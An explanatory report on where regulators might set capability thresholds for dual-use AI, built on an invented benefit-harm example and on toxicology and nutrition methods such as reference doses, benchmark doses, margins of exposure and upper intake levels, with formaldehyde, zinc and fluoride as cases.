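# Where to draw regulatory lines for AI capabilities that help at modest levels and endanger at high ones

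## What does it mean for a capability to help at first and then endanger?

Developers and lawmakers increasingly tie safeguards on artificial intelligence to what a model can do, and many of the abilities that worry them are also useful. In biology, a model that can explain how an infection spreads helps students and doctors deciding which patients to isolate. A model that knows enough to guide someone through the laboratory work of a weapons project probably helps vaccine researchers more, but it also helps attackers. Somewhere between those two models, the extra danger may overtake the extra help, and a regulator who wants to draw a line has to estimate where this happens, if it happens at all. Persuasion and autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision, raise similar worries.

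Such abilities are usually called dual-use, because people can use them for "good or for evil", as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) puts it. Both uses often depend on the same skill. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists writing experimental protocols, troubleshooting laboratory problems and designing proteins among the abilities that could speed up drug discovery but could also help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. This overlap makes it hard to remove only the dangerous part. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, considers removing dangerous capabilities from a model outright, but finds that the technique remains elusive and may damage too many good uses to be practical. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026),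 broadly suppressing capabilities could hold back medicine, public health and defensive research.

### Benefit, harm and the difference between them

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. A capability is what a model can do when someone uses it well, as distinct from what it tends to do (its propensity) and what its developer permits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates testing for capability, which helps show which hazards exist, from testing for propensity, which helps show how likely the system is to cause harm with the abilities it has.

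Let c stand for the level of one capability. B(c) is the total benefit people get from a model at that level and H(c) is the total harm, each compared with a world that lacks the model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, count harm in this way, subtracting what they would expect attackers to do without AI. Net benefit is then

N(c) = B(c) − H(c)

Subtracting harms from benefits relies on two large, unstated assumptions. It treats the capability as a single number, although knowledge of biology consists of many skills. It also puts cured patients and victims of an attack on one scale, which requires a value judgment that testing can't provide.

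Two values of the capability level c matter most. The turning point is the level at which net benefit N is greatest. Beyond it, any increase in c adds more harm than benefit. The break-even point is the higher level at which total harm equals total benefit and N has fallen to zero.

### A worked example

It may seem odd that N should rise and then fall when more capability always brings more benefit and always brings more harm. The difference between two rising curves can do exactly that if benefit levels off while harm accelerates. Some invented numbers show how. Let c run from 0 to 10, with

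B(c) = 10c − 0.5c²

H(c) = 0.1c³

| Level c | Total benefit B | Total harm H | Net benefit N | Growth rate of benefit | Growth rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.8 | 17.2 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 32 | 6.4 | 25.6 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 4.34 | 34.0 | 8.2 | 25.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 42 | 21.6 | 20.4 | 4 | 10.8 |
| 7.81 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 0 | 2.2 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | −50 | 0 | 30 |

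Benefit grows at the rate 10 − c and harm at the rate 0.3c². N stops rising where the two rates are equal, so 0.3c² + c − 10 = 0 and the turning point is c ≈ 4.34. Setting B equal to H and dividing by c gives c² + 5c − 100 = 0, so the break-even point is c ≈ 7.81.

At the turning point, total harm is only about a quarter of total benefit. A model at level 6 does roughly twice as much good as harm, but people would be better off with a model at level 4. Which point should matter to a regulator depends on the alternative. The turning point is the natural line if the alternative is a slightly weaker model, but if the alternative is no model of this kind, any model short of the break-even point is worth having. This reasoning assumes the regulator knows both curves exactly, and no regulator does.

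The argument that real benefit curves flatten is informal: once a model explains an infection correctly, a better model has little to add for the student. The argument that harm curves steepen is more definite. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from one type of attack as the number of attempts, times the probability of success, times the harm per success. An attack with several stages succeeds only if every stage does, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has the same chance at each, equal gains in skill add more and more danger: the whole attack works about 3 times in 10,000 at 20 percent per stage, 1 time in 100 at 40 percent, 8 times in 100 at 60 percent, and 33 times in 100 at 80 percent.

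That argument has limits. If the model cannot help with one of the stages, that stage caps the overall chance of success, and according to Bengio and colleagues, some experts think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still hold novices back. Where an attacker has several routes to the same goal, each further improvement in capability can add less risk than the last. Anterola and colleagues apply this to the first step of a cyberattack. An intruder with an 80 percent chance of getting in by phishing, which means tricking someone into giving access, gains only 10 percentage points from a second, independent route that works half the time.

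### Why "inflection point" is the wrong phrase

People often call the level at which a capability turns dangerous an inflection point. In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes the direction in which it bends, which can happen even if the curve rises throughout. In the worked example, N has no inflection point between 0 and 10. Its second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes, is −1 − 0.6c, which is negative throughout that range, so the curve always bends downward. N does have a turning point and a break-even point, and regulators mean one of those.

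An inflection point can be a misleading guide to where harm overtakes benefit. Many dose-response curves (graphs of how an effect changes as the amount of something increases) are S-shaped, with an inflection point where they are steepest. On an S-shaped harm curve, harm grows fastest at that point, but it may already far exceed the benefit or still be a small fraction of it.

### Thresholds and uplift

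A capability threshold is a stated level of capability at which extra safeguards or restrictions apply. It would be a point on the horizontal axis in a graph of the worked example. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which a developer may go ahead with a model below the threshold, but must put adequate safety measures in place before going ahead with one above it. A risk threshold, which belongs on the vertical axis, is a stated amount of expected harm, or a probability of harm, that someone has judged too high. The harm curve converts one kind of threshold into the other. With H = 0.1c³, a ceiling of 5 units of harm corresponds to a capability level of about 3.68. This conversion doesn't include benefit, so a ceiling on harm will coincide with the turning point only by chance or by deliberate choice.

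Companies mostly use capability thresholds, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found, largely because capability is easier to test than risk. But capability is an imperfect measure of risk, because an attacker without the model still has textbooks and search engines. H depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. A ratio of 1.0 means no uplift, and 5.0 means people do five times as well. If people could not do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a signal for the closest scrutiny.

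However, a ratio leaves out the starting point. Going from 1 chance in a million to 5 in a million gives an uplift of 5.0, and so does going from 10 percent to 50 percent, but the second increase adds far more expected harm.

### Capability, access and use

The idea of a "dose" of AI comes from toxicology, where limits usually apply to how much of a chemical a person takes in. For AI, "dose" can mean a model's capability, how many people have access to the model, or how much each of them uses it. Use per person is closest to a chemical dose, while capability is more like the strength of a drug.

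According to *Recital 110* of the European Union's AI Act, an explanatory passage that accompanies the law, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", two of these quantities. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, and argue that it brings its own risks. A slight political slant in a chatbot does little to one user but may shift opinion across millions, even if the chatbot is not especially capable. In their view, reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, though its harms are almost certainly happening already. They see no consensus on the probability or severity of catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

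Wider access moves the turning point only when it changes harm and benefit in different proportions. If twice as many people use a model and both benefit and harm double, N doubles at every level and the turning point stays at 4.34. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, could change the proportions, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues represent the effect of access with a multiplier on harm, which equals 1 for ordinary public access through a developer's servers, less for access restricted to vetted users, and possibly more for open weights. They chose their values for illustration. If open release doubled harm in the worked example and left benefit unchanged, the turning point would drop to 3.33 and the break-even point to 5.93.

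Capability and access also grow together. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training: more organizations can afford a model of a given capability, and the same budget buys a more capable model. Smaller investors can later reach a capability that only the largest could reach at first.

Measuring the effects of how much each person uses an AI system requires a different kind of study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomized trial, examined how loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use varied with daily minutes of chatbot use. Participants were less lonely by the end of the trial but also socialized less with real people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

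### When one outcome reverses by itself

In the worked example, only the difference between benefit and harm reverses direction, but some outcomes reverse on their own. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions of one chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. The moderately warm versions were the most engaging and likeable, and the warmest did worse. Attachment also peaked at moderate warmth. The warm versions' lead over the cold ones on engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues varied a trait of behavior, so the result shows that AI can produce a curve of this kind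 but leaves open whether any capability does.

The two cases require a regulator to measure different things. When a single outcome reverses, one experiment with enough dose levels can reveal the peak. No single experimental outcome measures the net benefit N, so someone has to estimate the benefits B and harms H separately, decide how to weigh them, and subtract. The result changes whenever defenses improve or new uses appear.

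In *Opinion on the impact of non‐monotonic dose responses*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, More, Benford and colleagues (2021) call a dose-response curve non-monotonic if its slope changes sign within the range of doses examined. With vitamins and minerals, two processes overlap: deficiency at low intakes and toxicity at high ones. In hormesis, by contrast, a substance stimulates a bodily response at low doses and inhibits the same response at high doses.

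Apparent reversals often don't hold up when checked. More and colleagues describe an earlier review of 179 animal data sets from studies that had reported signs of a reversal. Only 10 passed all six of the reviewers' checks, which included whether random variation or a single outlying dose group could explain the pattern. In most of the 179, an outlying dose group was the likely cause.

The idea that an AI capability helps and then endangers is also a hypothesis, and it needs testing for each capability. Benefit might not level off. Bengio and colleagues describe AI "co-scientists" that have rediscovered unpublished findings, and such systems could make the most capable models the most valuable by a wide margin. Harm might level off if causing it requires a step the model cannot help with. Some capabilities might do more harm than good from the start. Net benefit, N, might even fall and then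 recover, if stronger models improved vaccines and pathogen detection faster than they improved weapons. A regulatory line at the first peak would then forgo a larger benefit later, though people would have to live through the dip to reach it.

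## How do toxicologists turn a dose-response curve into a limit?

Toxicologists work on a simpler version of this problem. For a contaminant or an industrial chemical, they usually leave out benefit and need only the harm curve. (Vitamins and minerals, which people need in small amounts, require a different method.) Even so, toxicologists rarely have data on the part of the curve that matters, because people take in small amounts over many years, while most of the data come from animals given much larger amounts. To set a limit, they work from doses where researchers can see harm down to doses where they expect none.

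### From an animal study to a reference dose

An assessor first chooses the critical effect, usually the harmful effect that appears at the lowest dose. This requires studies that covered many organs and outcomes, because an assessor can't choose an effect that no researcher looked for. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), says that statistics alone should not settle the choice. The assessor also has to judge whether the effect matters for human health.

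The next step is to find the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which researchers found no evidence of harm compared with an untreated control group. The next dose up, where the harm is statistically significant, is the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL). Finding both levels takes a control group and several dose groups, with enough animals in each.

The assessor then divides the NOAEL by uncertainty factors, usually 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals and another 10 in case some people are more sensitive than others. The result is a reference dose, an amount that a person should be able to take in every day without appreciable risk:

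reference dose = NOAEL / (10 × 10)

*Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025) explains that both factors cover differences in how bodies process a substance and in how tissues respond to it. Measurements of those differences for a particular chemical can replace the default value of 10 for each factor. Assessors often add further factors if the study was short, or if even its lowest dose did harm and so gave them a LOAEL but no NOAEL.

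Suppose two teams feed a substance to rats and count the animals with liver damage. One team uses 50 rats per group and the other uses 10, and both find the same percentages.

| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Damaged livers, 50 rats per group | Damaged livers, 10 rats per group | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 10% |
| 30 | 15 | 3 | 30% |
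| 100 | 30 | 6 | 60% |

In the larger study, 10 mg/kg is the LOAEL. If the substance were harmless, all five damaged livers would be in the dosed group by chance only about 3 percent of the time, which is below the customary 5 percent cutoff. The NOAEL is therefore 3 mg/kg, and dividing it by 100 gives a reference dose of 0.03 mg/kg, or about 2 mg a day for a 70 kg person.

### Why a weaker study can yield a laxer limit

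In the smaller study, three of the 10 rats given 30 mg/kg had damaged livers, against none in the control group. That could easily be chance, since a difference that large would occur about 11 percent of the time if the dose had no effect. Only the result at 100 mg/kg is statistically significant, so the NOAEL is 30 mg/kg despite the damaged livers, and the reference dose is 0.3. The limit is ten times as high because the team used fewer rats.

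This is a general weakness of the method. Studies with small groups or insensitive measurements tend to produce higher NOAELs, according to More and colleagues, and if no dose shows a significant effect, the highest dose tested becomes the NOAEL. A company that pays for its own safety studies would have a reason to keep them small, although official test guidelines limit how small it could make them. More and colleagues also estimate that the effect missed at the NOAEL, averaged over many studies, is close to 10 percent for yes-or-no outcomes such as liver damage and about 5 percent for continuous ones such as organ weight.

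Dose spacing also affects the limit, because the NOAEL can only be one of the tested doses. If the larger team had tested 1 mg/kg instead of 3, the NOAEL would have been 1 and the limit three times as strict.

### The benchmark dose

The benchmark dose method uses the whole curve instead of comparing one group at a time with the controls. The assessor fits a curve to all the data, chooses a small but meaningful response, and reads off the dose that produces it. That dose is the benchmark dose, or BMD, and the chosen response is the benchmark response. For a yes-or-no outcome, where P(d) is the probability of the effect at dose d, the BMD for a 10 percent response is usually the dose at which

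[P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)] = 0.10

The left side is the share of animals that the substance harms among those that would otherwise have stayed healthy. In the rat example no control animal was affected, so P(0) is zero. A simple curve for such data is

P(d) = 1 − e^(−bd)

where b sets how fast the risk rises. The best fit to either study is b ≈ 0.0097, so

BMD = −ln(0.9) / b ≈ 0.105 / 0.0097 ≈ 10.9 mg/kg

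Because the true curve could be steeper than the best fit, the assessor uses the lower confidence bound on the BMD, known as the BMDL, usually at the 95 percent level. The steepest curve within that bound has b ≈ 0.0122 with 50 rats per group and b ≈ 0.0159 with 10, because smaller groups leave more uncertainty.

| | 50 rats per group | 10 rats per group |
|---|---|---|
| NOAEL (mg/kg) | 3 | 30 |
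| Reference dose from the NOAEL | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| BMD for a 10 percent response | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| BMDL | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Reference dose from the BMDL | 0.086 | 0.066 |

The weaker study now gives the stricter limit, so anyone who wants a higher limit has a reason to pay for better data. For the larger study, the method is less strict than the old one, allowing almost three times as much as the NOAEL does. For both starting points, More and colleagues apply the same uncertainty factors.

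The example understates the uncertainty because it assumes that the shape of the curve is known. More and colleagues recommend averaging over many shapes (16 models for continuous outcomes) with a Bayesian method that can also use prior knowledge about the effect. Poor data can put the BMDL far below any plausible value of the true BMD, and they doubt that an assessor should use the BMDL at all in that case.

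The benchmark response is also a choice. A 10 percent response is near the smallest effect that many animal studies can detect, and is not meant as an acceptable rate of liver damage. Choosing 1 percent would lower the BMD in the example to about 1 mg/kg. That is below every dose the researchers gave, so the result would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The method works best with several doses that produce effects of different sizes, including small ones. Regulators have no such series of observations for the worst harms that people fear from AI.

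### Is there a safe dose?

A reference dose assumes that the body can cope with a small enough amount. The linear no-threshold model assumes instead that any dose adds some risk, in proportion to its size. Suppose the rats had developed liver tumors. A straight line from a 10 percent risk at the BMDL of 8.6 mg/kg down to zero gives a risk of about 0.0116 per mg/kg. If a regulator accepts one extra case per million people, the limit is 0.000086 mg/kg, a thousand times stricter than the reference dose of 0.086 mg/kg from the same data.

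One argument for the linear model is that people vary. Even if everyone has a threshold, thresholds differ, and in a large population somebody may already be at theirs. Another argument applies when a chemical speeds up a process that already causes disease, or acts in the same way as other chemicals people already take in. The population is then already partway up the curve, where the slope is positive, so a small added dose causes a roughly proportional increase in cases.

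Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*, reply to both arguments. (One of the ten authors worked at the Dow Chemical Company.) They accept that the argument from existing disease is plausible for substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA, because a mutation either happens or doesn't, and one mutated cell can multiply into a tumor. Most other diseases, in their view, begin only when the body's control systems fail, and those systems absorb small disturbances. If they didn't, a millionth of a gram of aspirin would give somebody a stomach hemorrhage. They argue that human variety widens the curve without making it straight. Differences in sensitivity multiply, so a threefold difference in uptake and a fivefold difference in metabolism make a fifteenfold difference overall. Many such factors together produce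 a lognormal distribution of thresholds, which gives a curve that is flat near zero. They attribute the straight lines in some studies of human populations to errors in measured exposure.

The point about lognormal thresholds is correct, but it matters much less if people already have a background exposure that acts in the same way. Suppose the median threshold is 100 units and about two thirds of people have thresholds between 33 and 300. With no background exposure, a dose of 1 unit affects about 1 person in 70,000, and doubling the dose affects 13 times as many. With a background of 10 units, an added unit affects about 4 more people in 1,000, and doubling the addition roughly doubles that number. The curve is then nearly straight for small additions, even though everyone has a threshold.

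Much therefore depends on whether a new dose adds to what is already there. Rhomberg and colleagues think this needs evidence for each chemical, and that shared effects belong in assessments of mixtures. They and their opponents agree that a curve can be straight very close to zero without being straight all the way up to the doses that researchers tested. The thousandfold difference in the tumor example comes from drawing a straight line from the tested doses all the way down to zero, which may overstate the risk.

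Direct observation is unlikely to settle the question for cancer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that about 20 percent of Americans are expected to die of solid cancers anyway. A study would need roughly two million people in each of two groups to reliably detect an increase from 20.0 to 20.1 percent, even if the groups were alike in smoking, diet and everything else.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed new radiation rules, after an executive order directed it to reconsider the linear model. The commission kept that model because it found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no alternative model ready for use. But it proposed to stop requiring operators to keep exposures already below the legal dose limits "as low as is reasonably achievable", because it thought the requirement had led them to spend heavily on reducing risks that might be zero. A regulator can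 change its decision about how much harm is worth preventing without changing its model of harm, as the NRC proposed to do.

### Margin of exposure

When regulators assume that a substance has no safe dose, they can't give a reference dose for it. They can still tell people to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable, which was the usual advice in the EU until 2005, but this gives officials no way to decide which of many contaminants to deal with first. EFSA's answer was the margin of exposure:

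margin of exposure = BMDL / estimated human exposure

Unlike setting a reference dose, the calculation requires data on how much of the substance people take in. A larger margin means less concern. For substances that cause cancer by reacting with DNA, EFSA regards a margin of 10,000 or more as a low concern if the BMDL comes from an animal study and is based on a 10 percent response. Bennekou and colleagues explain the figure as the usual 100 for differences between species and between people, multiplied by another 100. The second 100 allows for differences in how well people repair their DNA, and for the BMDL being a dose with a measurable effect, below which the shape of the curve is unknown.

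Ethyl carbamate, a carcinogen in some foods and alcoholic drinks, has a BMDL of 0.3 mg/kg a day, or 18,000 micrograms a day for a 60 kg person. According to *Ethyl carbamate in Swedish and American smokeless tobacco products*, people take in at most about 1 microgram a day from food other than alcoholic drinks, so the margin is 18,000 and the concern is low. Aflatoxin B1, a mold toxin found in nuts, is far more potent. *Aflatoxin B1 levels, dietary exposure and cancer risk assessment* uses a BMDL of 0.4 micrograms per kg a day, so the same person's margin would fall below 10,000 at any intake above 0.0024 micrograms a day.

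If the linear model were correct, a margin of 10,000 would correspond to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 (10 percent divided by 10,000), but EFSA does not claim that. Bennekou and colleagues treat the margin as a way to set priorities, and officials may still act to reduce exposure when the margin is above 10,000. EFSA also holds that nobody should deliberately add such substances to food, whatever the margin.

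### The dispute over formaldehyde

A current US dispute over formaldehyde, a gas used to make composite wood products, involves almost every step of the procedure. Formaldehyde causes cancer in people. In December 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2025) proposed to assess it by a different critical effect, sensory irritation, such as stinging eyes and noses. The agency argued that preventing irritation would also protect people from cancer, and it stopped relying on its own scientists' 2024 estimate of cancer risk per unit of exposure. *Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (Bohaty, 2025) gives the new starting point as 0.3 parts per million, with an uncertainty factor of 1. The EPA still finds that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk, but some workplace uses would no longer count toward that finding under the new figures, according to AIHA's *EPA Proposes Threshold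 for Formaldehyde Risk* (2025). The public could comment on the draft until February 2026.

California's environmental health office, OEHHA (2026), objected to the choice of effect, the threshold and the uncertainty factor. On the threshold, it cited the EPA's own 2005 guidelines, which call for linear extrapolation when a carcinogen reacts with DNA and directly causes mutations, and also as a default when nobody has established how the substance causes cancer. Among the EPA's expert advisers, a National Academies panel accepted that formaldehyde damages DNA directly, but most members of the EPA's chemicals committee doubted that there was enough evidence that this damage contributes to cancer of the upper throat. OEHHA argues that such a disagreement is a reason to use the linear default. That would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a threshold, and the guidelines as OEHHA quotes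 them support this.

The irritation data come from human volunteers, so the uncertainty factor doesn't need to cover differences between species, but people still differ from one another. An earlier draft divided by 3 to allow for this. The EPA now proposes to divide by 1, partly because about half of the 41 volunteers in one key study were hypersensitive. OEHHA replies that the researchers identified those people by their reaction to carbon dioxide, not formaldehyde, and that all 41 were healthy adults aged 20 to 40. The World Health Organization (WHO) used two of the same studies and applied a factor of 5, and the European Chemicals Agency later adopted the WHO's value. Dividing 0.3 ppm by 5 would give 0.06 ppm. Another study found more nose and throat irritation among adults and children at levels above about 0.065 ppm, less than a quarter of the EPA's proposed figure.

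## How are limits set for substances that people need in small amounts?

Children who get too little zinc grow poorly, and people who take too much become short of copper, so a limit on zinc can do harm by being too low as well as too high. An overly strict limit on formaldehyde, by contrast, costs manufacturers and their customers money, but nobody's health depends on breathing the gas. Nutrition is therefore the closest regulatory precedent for an AI capability that helps at modest levels and endangers people at high ones.

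### Two risk curves

Nutritionists used to worry about people getting too little of a substance and toxicologists about people getting too much, and the two groups rarely worked together. WHO's *Principles And Methods For The Assessment Of Risk From Essential Trace Elements* (2002) was an attempt to combine their methods. For some elements, the amount people need is close to the amount they can tolerate, and the two may overlap.

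The method uses one curve for the share of people at risk of deficiency, which falls as intake rises, and another for the share at risk of toxicity, which rises. Together they form a U, with the acceptable range of oral intake at the bottom. At the lower end of that range, 2.5 percent of people are still at risk of deficiency, and at the upper end, ideally, about 2.5 percent would show the first minimal signs of excess. The 2.5 percent figure corresponds to two standard deviations from the average, and WHO lets assessors change it if the effects are severe.

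Suppose people need an average of 10 mg of a nutrient a day, with a standard deviation of 2 mg, and it starts to harm them at an average of 30 mg, with a standard deviation of 5 mg. The acceptable range runs from 10 + 2 × 2 = 14 mg to 30 − 2 × 5 = 20 mg. If harm started at an average of 22 mg, the upper end would be 12 mg, below the lower end, and no single intake would suit nearly everybody.

Most nutrients have a gap between the curves because the body absorbs less and excretes more as intake rises. AI capabilities have no such built-in control, so they may not have a comfortable gap.

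WHO also asks assessors to compare effects of similar seriousness at both ends of the range. Comparing a slight chemical change from excess with severe illness from deficiency would set the whole range too low. The method excludes lead, mercury and cadmium, which have no known benefit at any dose.

### The recommended intake and the upper level

In Europe, two numbers mark the range of daily intakes in which the risks of getting too little and too much are both very low. The lower number is the population reference intake, or recommended intake, which is enough for almost everyone. The higher is the tolerable upper intake level. *Guidance for establishing and applying tolerable upper intake levels for vitamins* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, 2024), written for EFSA, defines it as the most a person can take in daily over the long term, from all dietary sources, without an expected risk to health.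 The upper level is not a target, and going over it occasionally won't necessarily do harm.

Some nutrients are also regulated chemicals. Farmers use copper as a pesticide, and food companies use phosphates as additives. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Statement on the derivation of Health‐Based Guidance Values (HBGVs) for regulated products* that the usual method for additives and pesticides assumes that zero exposure carries no risk. That assumption is false for nutrients, and a limit below what people need would make no sense.

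Default uncertainty factors can produce exactly such a limit, so EFSA chooses a factor for each nutrient separately. Turck and colleagues give these examples:

| Nutrient | Starting point per day | Divided by | Upper level for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selenium | 330 µg (lowest adverse level) | 1.3 | 255 µg |
| Vitamin D | 250 µg (lowest adverse level) | 2.5 | 100 µg |
| Vitamin B6 | 50 mg (lowest adverse level) | 4 | 12 mg |
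| Copper | 5 mg (no adverse effect) | 1 | 5 mg |

These factors are far below the usual 100 because the data come from people and the first effects are mostly mild or reversible. In the selenium trial, the supplement caused hair loss, the sign of excess, in fewer than 1 in 100 participants. For copper, the assessors started from the point where the body begins to retain the metal, well before it does damage, which already built in a safety margin. For vitamin B6, a study in dogs provides a cross-check. With a factor of 300, it gives a limit of about 12 mg for a 70 kg adult, almost the same as the human data give with a factor of 4.

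Factors also grow with the severity of the harm. According to *The upper level*, the factor for vitamin C is 1.5, because the harm is temporary diarrhea, and the factor for folate is 5, partly because the harm is neurological. A regulator would have trouble justifying a small margin for AI in the same way, because the worst harms people fear from AI are severe and irreversible.

An upper level may leave out people with an unusual sensitivity, such as a genetic condition, because covering them would lower the limit for everyone else. Turck and colleagues think screening, labels and medical advice protect these people better. Restricting one dangerous AI function to vetted users, instead of weakening the model for everyone, follows similar reasoning.

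If the data are too limited to show where harm begins, EFSA may set a "safe level of intake" instead. This is the highest intake at which assessors are reasonably confident of no harm, and they may base it on what healthy people already consume. An AI regulator could similarly base a safe level on the capabilities of models already in wide use. But a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety if the catastrophe would be rare or take attackers years to prepare.

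### The zinc calculation

The US upper level for zinc comes from a small study. Eighteen healthy women aged 25 to 40 took 50 mg of extra zinc a day for 10 weeks, and the activity of a copper-dependent enzyme in their red blood cells fell. The researchers hadn't recorded the women's diets, so the US panel that set the limit added 10 mg for food, based on a national survey. That made 60 mg the lowest adverse level. The panel divided it by 1.5, to allow for differences between people and for the lack of a dose without an effect:

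60 / 1.5 = 40 mg a day

With the default factor of 10 for differences between people, the limit for zinc would have been 6 mg. The recommended US intake is 11 mg for men and 8 mg for women. The panel estimated that men need 9.4 mg on average and women 6.8 mg, with a standard deviation of about 10 percent. If needs follow a normal distribution, nearly all men and about 88 percent of women need more than 6 mg, so the default limit would have made most people deficient if they had kept to it.

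The factor of 1.5 is a judgment, though, and other experts have set different limits. According to *Safety and efficacy of zinc chelates of lysine and glutamic acid*, the European Union's upper level of 25 mg comes from dividing 50 mg, a dose with no adverse effect, by 2. *Zinc deficiency as possible link between immunosenescence and age-related diseases* gives the WHO's figure as 45 mg for men. *Zinc Toxicity* favors the European limit because several studies found nausea, cramps and poorer absorption of iron and copper at high intakes, but its conclusion also describes deficiency as the more common problem.

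The European limit of 25 mg of zinc a day leaves less room above the recommended intake. EFSA recommends 16.3 mg a day for men who eat a lot of phytate, a compound in grains and legumes that binds zinc in the gut.

A safety margin therefore sacrifices some of the benefit when the substance is useful. The invented curves from the start of this report show how much could be lost for a capability. A regulator who sets the limit at half the turning point gives up 29 percent of the net benefit, and one who sets it at a tenth gives up 84 percent. Setting the limit too high is worse still, since net benefit at twice the turning point is −16. Some margin is sensible if the curves are uncertain, but its size should depend on both curves.

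Dividing also requires a scale with a true zero. Zinc intake in milligrams has one, so 30 mg is half as much as 60 mg, but a model with half the test score of another may not have half the capability.

### Putting gains and losses on one scale

An upper level is set to protect people from harm, without counting the benefits of the substance. Some decisions require weighing both, such as whether to advise people to eat more oily fish, which contains fatty acids that are good for the heart but can also contain methylmercury and dioxins.

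*Guidance on risk–benefit assessment of foods* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2024) describes EFSA's three-tier method. Assessors first compare existing limits and recommended intakes with what people eat, and stop if the risks clearly outweigh the benefits or vice versa. Otherwise, they may count how many people exceed a limit or fall short of a requirement. The third tier estimates health effects, such as cases of disease, and usually needs much more data.

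To compare different diseases, assessors often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which represents one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = years lost to early death + (cases × years of illness × severity weight)

The severity weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose that advice to eat more fish prevents 100 deaths that would each have taken 10 years of life. That saves 1,000 DALYs. Suppose it also gives 2,000 children a slight learning difficulty for 70 years, with a weight of 0.01. That causes a loss of 1,400 DALYs, so the advice does more harm than good. With a weight of 0.005, the loss is only 700 DALYs and the advice is worth giving. A related unit, the quality-adjusted life year, counts healthy life gained instead of lost.

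National authorities told EFSA that a single DALY total helped them little in writing dietary advice. More and colleagues therefore want assessors to report cases, deaths and severity alongside it, and to involve the responsible officials when the result depends on value judgments.

Comparing risks with benefits also changes which statistics are appropriate. More and colleagues prefer the central estimate of the benchmark dose to the cautious lower bound, and they advise against default uncertainty factors where better data exist. Applying caution only to the harms would bias the comparison. More and colleagues also count every relevant effect, not just the most sensitive one, and consider what people would eat instead.

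The benchmark dose method does not directly apply to nutrients because their risk curves are U-shaped. The method measures responses against an unexposed group, but people with no intake of a nutrient would be ill. A U-shaped curve also has the same level of risk at two doses. Assessors can adapt the method, as EFSA did for vitamin D in infants, but they have to choose a healthy intake as the baseline. For AI, the baseline can be life without the models, which people have experienced, but two levels of capability can still have the same net benefit.

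How much the severity weights matter depends on the gap between the curves. The table shows the intake of the invented nutrient with the lowest total harm, assuming that everyone takes in the same amount.

| | Harm starts at 30 mg on average | Harm starts at 22 mg on average |
|---|---|---|
| Best intake if excess and deficiency are equally bad | 16.2 mg | 14.1 mg |
| People deficient / harmed by excess | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.9% / 5.8% |
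| Best intake if excess is ten times as bad | 15.0 mg | 12.1 mg |
| People deficient / harmed by excess | 0.6% / 0.1% | 14% / 2.4% |

When the gap between too little and too much is wide, people who disagree about how to weigh the two harms can accept almost the same intake, since nearly everyone is fine either way. But if the gap is narrow, the choice of weight decides whether 2 percent or 14 percent of people get too little.

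### Fluoride in drinking water

More and colleagues say water fluoridation might need a risk-benefit assessment before it starts. Fluoride is not on WHO's list of essential trace elements, but it protects teeth. Since 2015 the US Public Health Service has recommended 0.7 mg per liter of drinking water. The EPA's enforceable limit is 4 mg per liter, which the agency set in the 1980s to prevent a crippling bone disease.

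The current dispute over fluoride is about whether it affects children's intelligence. In August 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that fluoride exposure above the level people get from water with 1.5 mg per liter is associated with lower IQ in children. It found too little evidence to judge the effect of 0.7 mg per liter. A month later Edward Chen, a federal judge in California, ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 mg per liter poses an unreasonable risk under the Toxic Substances Control Act and ordered the EPA to respond.

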